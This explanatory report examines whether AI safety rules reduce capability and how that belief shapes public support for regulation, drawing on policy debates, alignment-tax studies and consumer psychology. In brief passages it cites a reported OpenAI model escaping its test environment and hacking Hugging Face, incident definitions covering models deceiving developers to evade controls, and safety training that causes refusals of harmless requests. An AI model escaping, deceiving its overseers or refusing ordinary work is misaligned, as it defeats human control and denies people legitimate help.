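# Public beliefs that AI safety requirements reduce capability, and their effect on support for regulation

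## The belief and how it could change support for regulation

AI safety requirements are laws or company rules that require developers to test, restrict, monitor or delay an AI system to prevent harm. Opponents often say these rules reduce capability, meaning what an AI system can do, or cause a firm or country to lose its lead over rivals. The tradeoff belief is the belief that safety requirements have either of these effects. Researchers can measure part of the actual loss, but voters and legislators act on the loss they expect. A person can also expect a large loss and still support the rules, so knowing how many people hold the belief is not enough to tell how much it weakens support for regulation.

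### The dispute in American politics

The second Trump administration built its early AI policy around the belief that safety requirements reduce capability. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance and puts removing "red tape and onerous regulation" first among its measures for speeding up innovation. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It directs federal agencies to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI, and to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective.

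Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, makes the case from history. At two public events, according to the committee's *We Must Do Both*, he recalled that the United States chose light rules for the early internet while Europe required prior approval. He said the two economies were about the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50% larger. But Cruz attributed the gap to shale gas and oil as well as technology, and shale has nothing to do with internet rules, so the comparison supports less than he drew from it. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, judged that Cruz may be the Senate's most influential member on AI. Cruz's chairmanship will pass to a Democrat in January because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

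David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar" who still advises the president, warned against "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, in a June 2026 interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, so that "every month counts". How much of that lead a review would use up depends on what a laboratory does while it waits. If a review takes one month and all other work stops, each review uses up between a ninth and a sixth of the lead, and six to nine reviews eliminate it. If the laboratory trains its next model during the review, customers wait a month longer but the research lead does not change.

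A month later, Sacks had a new example in Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It beat leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks wrote that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down, and he listed the push for federal approval of models before release among the ways the country was hampering itself. He does not reject every safeguard. In the June interview, he compared Anthropic's Mythos model to a cyber weapon and said that evidence of a real problem would justify action.

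People on the other side dispute the premise that safety requirements conflict with leadership in AI. For example, *Regulate or Compete?*, a post in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, argues that firms and the public will not adopt AI widely until they trust it, and that one disaster can ruin an industry, as the Fukushima accident did for nuclear power in Japan. Its historical examples, unlike Cruz's, are of rules that prompted innovation. Car safety rules led manufacturers to airbags and antilock brakes. When Congress limited cardholders' liability for fraud in 1974, credit card networks had to bear the losses themselves, so they built one of the first commercial uses of neural networks to detect fraud. The post concedes that uniform rules for small and large models alike could stifle useful work. It dates from the time of GPT-4, and its confidence rests partly on how far Chinese models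 then trailed. That part has aged badly, but the argument about trust does not depend on it. The White House accepted part of that argument in its Action Plan, which attributes slow adoption in sectors such as healthcare partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk.

Chris Hyams, the former chief executive of the job site Indeed, challenged the race argument in a debate with Representative Jodey Arrington of Texas. Foxhall and Dey (2026), in *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*, report Arrington's position as "Zero risk means we lose". Hyams answered that China regulates AI tightly itself and builds much of its work on American models, so slowing the United States would also slow China, as a water skier slows with the motorboat. He added that a lack of clear rules also stifles companies. His argument about China holds only as long as Chinese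 laboratories depend on American ones. A Chinese model at the top of a coding leaderboard makes that dependence less certain but doesn't disprove it, since a laboratory that relies on American models can still lead on one kind of task.

The two camps have moved closer since Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a marked change in an administration that had spent months dismissing security risks from AI. At a Senate hearing in June, members of both parties warned that the country could lose its edge to China unless it strengthened safeguards, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). By December the White House was setting deadlines. AI companies will hire outside safety auditors by the end of December under a nonbinding accord, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's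 *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX among the companies, which also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

### Alignment-related regulation

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend and stay under human control. Alignment-related regulation is law aimed at keeping advanced AI safe and controllable, for instance by requiring testing, safety frameworks, audits or incident reports, or by limiting development. It does not include laws on deepfakes, hiring bias or data centers. This distinction matters when interpreting polls, because a respondent who supports "regulating AI" may have either kind of law in mind.

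California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which apply to developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models, are examples of the lighter kind. When both were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained that each would require large developers to publish a document describing how they assess and reduce risks and how they secure their models. The laws address alignment most plainly in their definitions of a critical safety incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that these include cases in which a model uses deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls, a scenario missing from a federal draft, the Great American AI Act.

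The proposals before Congress go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July text, from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), defined a catastrophic risk partly by scale: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A November revision added risks from AI that improves itself, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.
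- The MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

A narrower bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a kill switch. Lieu's office supported the bill by citing an OpenAI model that had escaped its testing environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

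These measures could plausibly hinder AI development to different degrees. Publishing a safety framework takes staff time, while a legal limit on the growth of capabilities slows development by design, which its supporters cannot deny. Sponsors of the milder bills deny that safety requirements conflict with capability. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the original FRONTIER Act, promised that it would protect Americans from catastrophe and keep the country ahead, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

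### Three versions of the cost belief

"Safety rules hold AI back" can mean that the product performs worse, that development takes longer, or that a firm or country falls behind its rivals. Politicians switch between these meanings. In *Will AI's Future be American?*, Cruz complained that outdated federal rules force developers "to design inferior products", which is a claim about performance. He then warned of a world order shaped by China, which is a claim about competitive position. Sacks's claim about months is about speed, but it also becomes a claim about competitive position when a rival is close behind.

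People can hold different versions of this belief about the same rule, such as a requirement to test models before release. A software engineer might expect a tested model to work better, because testers find faults that the developer then repairs, but to arrive two months late. Someone else might expect no delay, since tests can run alongside the last stage of development, but a worse product, because a nervous company will train the model to refuse harmless requests.

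Delay also doesn't necessarily mean losing to a competitor. Hyams accepts that rules might slow American companies but denies that China would gain. A laboratory could also lose market position without losing capability or pace, if it continued its research at full speed during a review while customers tired of waiting signed up with a Chinese competitor.

Regulation can affect how American laboratories rank against each other and how they rank against foreign competitors. A test that every American laboratory must pass would leave their order among themselves roughly unchanged, but it could change their standing against Chinese companies such as Moonshot. Cruz argues that only large technology companies can navigate a patchwork of heavy rules. If he is right, the same rules could help large American firms compete with smaller ones and hurt the country's position against China.

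A poll question about whether regulation will "harm innovation" combines all three, so two respondents who both say yes may disagree about every one of them.

### A simple model of support

How much a cost belief matters to a person depends on what else that person believes and wants. A piece of bookkeeping makes this explicit:

**net support = (expected safety gain × weight on safety) − (believed cost × weight on capability)**

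A person favors a rule when the result is above zero. The gain and the loss are beliefs about the world, and the weights are how much the person cares about each. "Capability" combines performance, speed and rank; a fuller version would subtract a separate product for each. The formula separates quantities that poll questions often mix, though people don't actually calculate it.

Consider Ana and Ben, two invented respondents. Gains and costs run from 0 to 10, weights from 0 to 1.

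| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Expected safety gain | 5 | 8 |
| Weight on safety | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Believed cost | 0 | 8 |
| Weight on capability | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Net support | 3.0 − 0 = 3.0 | 6.4 − 4.0 = 2.4 |

Ana thinks the rule would not reduce AI capability, while Ben thinks it would reduce it a great deal but wants the rule anyway. A pollster asks them whether safety should come first "even if" AI develops more slowly, a common wording in forced-choice questions. Both answer "safety", and they would do so even if they set aside their own beliefs and accepted the slowdown described in the question. If that slowdown counts as a loss of 5, Ana's total is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 and Ben's is 6.4 − 2.5 = 3.9.

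So we cannot infer the belief from the answer, which gives only the sign of a sum of four unknown parts. A believed capability loss of 0 fits that sign as well as a believed loss of 8.

If an advertisement convinces everyone that the rule's cost is 8, Ben's support does not change, because he already believed this. Ana's support falls to 3.0 − 3.2 = −0.2, so she now opposes the rule. A study showing that the cost is nil would not change Ana's original support but would raise Ben's to 6.4. Ana opposes the rule once she believes its cost is above 7.5, while Ben would do so only above 12.8, which is off the scale. A poll majority of people like Ana is therefore much more vulnerable to the industry's argument than a majority of people like Ben, even though the headline percentage is the same.

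In the model, each extra point of capability loss that a person expects from regulation lowers their support by the weight they place on capability. That weight is zero for someone who does not care whether AI advances quickly, so the belief has no effect on their support. Someone who wants AI to slow down counts delay as a benefit, so their weight is negative and believing that rules slow development raises their support.

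The China argument can also reduce support for regulation without changing anyone's belief that safety requirements reduce capability. Axios noted that American regulators cannot directly control a Chinese laboratory's release of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A voter who accepts this may conclude that blocking unsafe American models would leave equally dangerous Chinese ones in circulation, and so expect a smaller safety gain from regulation. Survey researchers could easily mistake this voter for someone worried about losing the race.

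### Which way the link runs

Suppose a survey finds that people who believe safety requirements reduce capability support regulation less. The belief may lower their support, as it does for Ana, or their opposition to regulation may lead them to accept the belief. For example, someone who already dislikes government regulation could hear that safety rules help China and adopt the claim as a respectable reason for a settled view. Disproving the claim would then change little, because that person would find another reason.

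A third possibility is that something else, probably trust in government or party loyalty, causes both the belief and opposition to regulation. A voter who trusts Cruz may adopt both views from him without reasoning from one to the other. Sacks's remark that AI "has become the new climate change" could lead listeners to see AI as part of an existing dispute between the parties.

A hypothetical survey shows how misleading this third case can be. It covers 100 people who trust the government and 100 who do not. The belief that safety requirements reduce capability is held by 20 of the trusting and 70 of the distrustful. Support for a rule is 80% in the first group and 40% in the second, among believers and nonbelievers alike. Across both groups, 44 of the 90 believers support the rule (49%), compared with 76 of the 110 others (69%), a 20-point gap that the belief did not cause.

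Comparing people with equal trust would reveal the error, but a survey can adjust only for what it has measured. A better method is an experiment in which researchers show a random half of the participants the argument that safety requirements reduce capability, then compare the two halves. They still need to measure the belief as well as support for regulation, because a text about China, for example, may make people care more about lost capability without changing how much they think the requirements would reduce it.

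### Samples and margins

In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so everyone on it has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small payments. Pollsters weight the answers so that the panel matches the country on traits such as age, education and party, but weighting cannot correct for traits they did not measure. For example, people who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than other people.

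Sampling error is the part of a poll's inaccuracy that comes from chance in who is selected. For a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error on a percentage near 50 is about 98 divided by the square root of *n*, in percentage points. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, University of Maryland, 2025) reports a survey of 1,202 respondents from opt-in panels, with a margin of 3.0 points. The formula gives 2.8. Neither margin includes errors from who joins a panel or how a question is worded.

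The same survey gives a real example of Ben's pattern, in which a person accepts that a rule has a drawback and supports it anyway. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against regulation convincing, including that "being so cautious will hurt innovation". Yet 79% favored making AI programs pass a government test before use, so at least 38% must have found the least persuasive of those arguments convincing and still backed the test. The programs made decisions in fields such as healthcare and hiring, so the result applies to alignment only by analogy. Respondents could also call an argument convincing without believing its conclusion.

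An opt-in panel is less of a problem in an experiment than in a poll. Random assignment makes the groups similar apart from what they read, so the difference between them is reliable for the participants, even if their overall level of support may differ from the country's by several percentage points.

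## What safety measures have been found to cost

AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Measurements of this tax are an imperfect check on the belief that safety requirements reduce capability. Most developers already do a good deal of safety work without a law, because few customers want a chatbot that helps people make bombs. Regulation adds to the tax only when it requires extra work, but most experiments measure the tax of safety work whether or not developers would have done it anyway.

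### General performance

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict huge amounts of text, through which it learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. They then fine-tune it with a much smaller set of examples or rewards, and most safety training happens at this stage. Fine-tuning changes some of the same internal numbers that the model uses for translation or algebra, so training it to refuse dangerous requests can make it worse at both.

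A lower score after safety training can mean that the model has lost a skill or has only stopped using it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests testing this by giving the fine-tuned model a few worked examples or a more careful prompt. If the skill returns, safety training suppressed it rather than erased it. The guide attributes part of the loss to fine-tuning examples that are too similar, which narrow the range of the model's answers. It advises engineers to stop training when the loss becomes unacceptable, typically a fall of 2–5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. This range is the loss engineers tolerate, not an estimate of how much safety training usually lowers scores.

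*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) reports the classic measurement, made on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers had people rank GPT-3's answers and then trained the model to produce the kind they ranked highly, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model's scores fell on tests of reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning recovered much of the loss. Sentence completion scores ended up higher than GPT-3's, but reading comprehension and translation scores were still lower.

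Yet people liked InstructGPT far more than the original GPT-3. They preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was much better for tasks such as drafting a letter, even though it scored lower on translation. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) then found that the effect of training could depend on a model's size. Training to be helpful and harmless lowered the test scores of their small models, but their two largest models did better on tests without worked examples and no worse on tests with them.

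Later work on RLHF found losses on much the same tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF reduced performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the parameters of separately trained versions of a model, but it still left a slight loss.

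Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have brought new attention to the tax. Huang and colleagues, in *Safety Tax* (2025), trained models to reason and then trained them to be safe. The first step improved reasoning but made the models more willing to give harmful answers. The second restored safety but significantly reduced reasoning accuracy on three benchmarks. The size of the loss depended on the safety examples. Training on DirectRefusal, a set that teaches a model to refuse after very little thought, made the models safer but less accurate than training on SafeChain, which contains longer reasoning written by a DeepSeek model.

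Huang and colleagues suspected that a model loses less capability when the safety examples resemble its own writing. DeepSeek-32B provides a rough test because it is related to the model that generated the SafeChain examples. SafeChain reduced harmful answers less in DeepSeek-32B than in other models, so the closer match did not remove the tradeoff between safety and capability.

Researchers have since tried other remedies. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. Another study in the same review found a better tradeoff with shorter reasoning in the safety examples. That is hard to reconcile with the DirectRefusal result, so the length of the reasoning is probably not the only factor. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes training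 on examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding the model for answers that a program can check.

Even the definition of the tax is in dispute. The 2025 survey defines it as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which settles the question in advance. *SAVeR$^2$* leaves room for a tax of zero:

**safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)**

A model whose score falls from 70 to 66 has a tax of 4, and one whose score rises from 70 to 72 has a tax of zero. This formula works for a single model, but averaging it across models can mislead. Suppose safety training has no real effect, and chance raises half of the models' scores by two points and lowers the other half by two. The average change is zero, but the average tax is one point, because the formula counts gains as zero. A fair estimate has to include the gains.

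None of these experiments tested the effect of a law. A duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident does not change the model, so it cannot directly lower the model's test scores. A law could lower them indirectly by pushing companies into heavier safety training than they would otherwise choose. The reasoning experiments suggest that such training, if done crudely, would substantially reduce capability.

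### Removing a dangerous ability

Some safety measures reduce a capability on purpose. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight successor to Kimi K3. A company cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so Moonshot limited what the model learned.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The skill came from security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for completing tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint,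 and counted how often the model took control of the program within three attempts.

A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for the older K3. The removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but canceled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. It also put Moonshot behind DeepSeek's rival open model, which scored 85.7% on the same test, but Moonshot was willing to be behind on this ability.

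The released model improved on K3 in other areas, as figures collected by Park (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*, show:

| Moonshot's internal test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Long coding tasks | 55.95 | 61.2 |
| Financial modeling | 50.4 | 57.6 |
| Financial research | 58.8 | 70.4 |
| Business operations | 8.9 | 37.0 |
| False claims (lower is better) | 23.4% | 8.3% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 33.3 | 81.0 |

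The launch post on the Kimi blog attributes "consistent gains in every domain" to much more reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro therefore differs from K3 in both the amount of reinforcement learning and the removal, which makes the table a poor test of the removal's effect. If the unfiltered version would have scored 63 on long coding tasks, for example, the removal lowered the score by 1.8 points, but the table would still show a gain. Only the hacking test has a published comparison with and without the removal.

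Coding is the ability most likely to suffer from the missing security data, because that material was mixed in with coding data. Yet K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, and it beat the leading American models on another long coding test. Those results are hard to reconcile with a large general loss. The model did much worse than American rivals on rebuilding whole programs and on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, where it scored 39.4 against 65.8 for GPT-6 Astra. But two other Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the maker of GLM, scored only 21.6 and 25.1 on HLE-Diamond, so missing security data probably doesn't explain that gap.

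The 9.5-point loss in hacking ability can also hurt defenders. Security teams use the same skill to find flaws in old code before criminals do, and Moonshot cites such teams as a reason to release open models.

### Time

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on slowing AI development that the company had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

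The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a far smaller estimate. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure Lifland considers slightly too low.

Both figures can be right. Six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, and two to three days is the resulting delay in AI reaching a dangerous level. The second delay is shorter because reaching that level depends on all the research leading up to it, and Anthropic did not stop that research. Its staff can spend the six weeks testing ideas with existing models, and the January run can then use what they learn. The company mostly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers by arriving earlier.

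A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to fine-tuning, in which case the delay would set the company back even less. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, a setback that measuring the delay in weeks leaves out.

A shorter wait can cost more time if developers repeat it. Amodei proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland projects these delays if the rules applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

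| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

The wait recurs with every AI model and interrupts the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, whereas the pretraining delay happens once and leaves most of that loop running. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They used the same underlying model of AI progress as Lifland, so their agreement is weak confirmation. They say the delays aren't longer because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

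The length of a delay written into a rule is a poor guide to the actual delay. Six weeks on paper can mean three days in practice, and two weeks can mean a month. A voter who hears that a law "delays AI by 60 days" could therefore overestimate or underestimate its effect.

### Money

The best-known estimates of compliance costs are for the European Union's AI Act and date from 2021, when the European Commission proposed the law. The Commission put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4%. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank skeptical of the law, estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a smaller business using a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

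The estimates differ so much partly because they are based on different kinds of companies. A business that already documents its products and checks their quality has little to add, whereas one that does neither must build a quality control system. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's supporting study, objected that critics were applying the study's highest figures to companies that would never face those costs. Neither estimate is very reliable on its own, because the Commission was promoting the law and the critics' think tank opposed it.

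Both estimates also concern systems for tasks such as hiring and lending, which alignment-related regulation does not cover. The Act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models depend on the computing power used in training, not on the price of a product.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which puts a rough limit on the burden relative to revenue. If a company just above the threshold needed ten full-time employees to comply, at $400,000 each, it would spend $4 million a year, or 0.8% of its revenue. The same staff would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue less than 0.01%. The staffing figure is hypothetical, but even ten times as many employees would cost 8% of revenue at the threshold. Cruz's complaint that heavy rules favor large technology companies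 therefore applies only weakly to these two laws, because smaller developers are exempt from the heaviest duties.

Safety training can also require little compute. Ouyang and colleagues used about 60 petaflop/s-days on RLHF for the largest InstructGPT model, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

Lost sales could matter more than any of this. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but he gave no amount. Investors did not seem alarmed by the latest delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). But this is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading in a newly listed company, and Amodei's essay contained much besides the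 delay.

### Which versions of the belief are accurate

Some safety training methods make AI perform worse, especially crude ones applied to reasoning models. But the belief that safety makes AI perform worse is false as a general rule, because the same kind of training has also made models more useful. Removing dangerous knowledge does lower capability, but in Moonshot's case the measured loss was 9.5 points on one kind of task, and the model still improved on its predecessor in every area the company reported.

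The belief that rules slow development is accurate for rules that impose a wait. Projected delays range from days to about five months. Rules that require only documents and incident reports should delay development far less.

Whether these delays justify the fear of losing to China depends on the size of the American lead, which Amodei puts at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If the pretraining delay were the full six weeks, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. At two to three days, it uses less than 2%. With the proposed 60-to-90-day waiting period, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up at least 29% of the lead and as much as 83%, if American companies waited and Chinese ones did not. Opponents of that rule have a serious argument about competitiveness, but the same argument does not automatically apply to a law that requires a company to publish its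 safety plan.

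## Psychology experiments on whether people expect safety to cost performance

Few voters have read the research on how safety measures affect performance, so when they hear that an AI system is safe, they have to guess how well it works. Psychologists have documented two habits of thought that lead to opposite guesses. In compensatory inference, people assume that a product strong on one quality must be weak on another, so they expect a safe AI to be less capable. Halo inference leads them to expect a more capable AI, because they assume that a product good in one respect is good in others.

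If compensatory inference is the norm, many people will believe that safety reduces capability before any politician says so. Ana, the invented respondent who thinks a rule would not reduce capability, has a net support of 3.0. If she inferred that the rule would reduce capability by 2, her support would fall to 2.2. If she made a halo inference and expected the rule to improve capability by 2, her support would rise to 3.8.

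### Why a strength can suggest a weakness

Chernev (2007), in *Jack of All Trades or Master of One?*, compared products that advertise a single feature with all-in-one products that advertise several. People rated the specialized product higher on its feature even when the all-in-one product was identical on that feature. For instance, a toothpaste that promises to prevent cavities might seem better at it than one that promises to prevent cavities and whiten teeth.

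This inference makes sense if competing products offer about the same overall value, because a product with an extra strength must then have a hidden weakness or a higher price. According to Kellogg Insight (2008), people stopped rating the all-in-one product lower when it cost more than the specialized one. By the same logic, a chatbot advertised as "powerful and safe" should seem less powerful than one advertised only as "powerful", unless the safe one costs more.

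*The Sustainability Liability* (Luchs, Naylor and colleagues, 2010) argued that the inference depends on what buyers want from a product. It proposed that people associate ethical products with gentleness and less ethical ones with strength, so an ethical baby shampoo should appeal to buyers more than an ethical car shampoo.

Their first study used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. Thirty-nine students took an average of 1.05 seconds per word when ethical companies shared a key with gentle products, and 1.47 seconds when they shared a key with strong products. The gentle words included "safe product", and the strong words included "powerful product" and "effective product". Because the researchers chose to put those words on opposite sides, the test only measured which side people associate with ethical companies, not whether they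 think safe products are ineffective.

The next three studies asked students about products:

- **Shampoo.** On a nine-point scale with 5 as neutral, 143 students preferred the more sustainable brand for both babies (7.48) and cars (6.83). The preference was weaker for cars, but sustainability was still an advantage.
- **Laundry detergent.** Sixty-eight students inspected two detergents and two T-shirts supposedly washed in them. On a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, students who answered for themselves had no clear preference (4.36). Those who answered for the "average person" favored the less sustainable brand (2.59).
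- **Car tires.** The researchers asked 281 students how strong the average American would think a tire was, on a nine-point scale. An ordinary tire scored 6.31 and a sustainable one 3.85. With a guarantee of strength, the scores were 7.61 and 6.00.

The guarantee reduced the gap between the tires by about a third, from 2.46 points to 1.61. The sustainable tire with a guarantee still scored slightly below the ordinary tire without one.

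The largest effects in these studies concern what students thought other people believed. Luchs and colleagues asked about other people because they suspected that students would exaggerate their own virtue. But students may also exaggerate how little others care about the environment. In the shampoo study, students who answered for themselves liked the sustainable brand about equally for baby shampoo and car shampoo.

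A field study of hand sanitizer partly answers this objection. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, the researchers put two bottles near a cafeteria entrance, with signs calling one eco-friendly and the other regular. When an observer sat nearby, 72% of users chose the eco-friendly bottle, compared with only 27% when the observer hid. People may therefore hide a preference for the conventional product, as Luchs and colleagues suspected. The study covered only 51 people, though, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to the two conditions.

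*When Going Green Backfires* (Newman, Gorlin and Dhar, 2014) found that people were less likely to buy a green product when they thought the company had intended the environmental benefit than when they thought it was a side effect. The products included a dish soap and a drain cleaner, according to Yale Alumni Magazine, which quotes Newman as explaining that people assume a company improving one quality is "taking it away from another dimension". *Communicating Eco-Friendly Benefits* (Newman, Gorlin and Dhar, 2016) suggested that a company could say it had been pursuing some other goal when it happened to make the product greener.

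That advice is hard for a company to follow under a safety law, because the law makes safety an official goal. If Newman is right, voters are likely to suspect that a laboratory complying with the law has diverted staff and money from making its AI more capable. They would sometimes be right, for example when a company moves researchers from capabilities to safety. A developer might avoid this suspicion by describing safety training as part of making a model more useful, which was true of InstructGPT.

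The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from another, more skeptical paper by Chernev. *Is Sustainability a Liability?* (Chernev, Blair and colleagues, 2025) tested scenarios from earlier research on more than 6,500 people and found that the penalty for sustainable products was very small and unlikely to matter in practice. It appeared only modestly for products that need strength, and sustainability could even help gentle products.

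Using archival data, Chernev and colleagues also found that people associate sustainability with poor performance less than they used to, which the researchers think explains why their results differ from earlier ones. Experience may have contributed to this change. The market share of sustainable consumer goods has grown an estimated seven times faster than that of conventional ones, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are Customers Skeptical of Eco-friendly Products?*, so more people have learned how well they work. But the results could also differ because the earlier studies were much smaller, and small studies are more likely to be published when chance has inflated their effects.

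Researchers disagree less about when the penalty appears. *When is Sustainability a Liability, and When Is It an Asset?* reports four experiments in which people expected products that need strength to be of lower quality when either the ingredients or the packaging were green. For gentle products, green ingredients raised expected quality. If AI follows the same pattern, people would likely expect a safer children's tutor to be better and a safer coding agent to be worse.

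### Why a safe technology can seem more useful

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people who judge a technology to be risky also tend to judge it less beneficial. This pattern depended on people's overall opinion of the technology.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argued in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that risk and benefit tend to rise together in the world, even though people judge riskier technologies to be less beneficial. Beneficial activities may be dangerous or safe, but few activities are both dangerous and useless, because societies tend to ban them. The researchers proposed that people judge both risk and benefit from a general feeling about a technology, called affect. Someone who likes nuclear power would then rate it as safe and useful without assessing either separately.

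If so, people should rely on the feeling more when they have less time to think. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power, and gave some of them about five seconds per rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit, calculated across people for each item, was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. (A correlation of −1 would mean the two ratings always moved in opposite directions, and 0 that they were unrelated.) For nuclear power, the correlation was −0.30 with the limit and −0.07 without. A second analysis, across items for each student, found a smaller difference of borderline significance.

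The researchers then tested for causation in an experiment with about 220 students at the University of Oregon. The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each technology, and rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. According to one text, nuclear power had a good safety record, partly because the federal government monitored and regulated the industry heavily and kept regulators at every plant. After students read it, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits.

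Of the older experiments, this one is the closest to the question of AI regulation, since students who read that the government tightly regulated a technology came to see it as more beneficial. But the students also read that the Three Mile Island accident had harmed no one's health and that engineers built plants to resist accidents, so the experiment can't separate the effect of regulation from the effect of this other good news.

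Individual students were also less consistent than the averages suggest. Across all the texts, the rating a text was meant to change moved in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved in the opposite direction in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the same direction in 23%.

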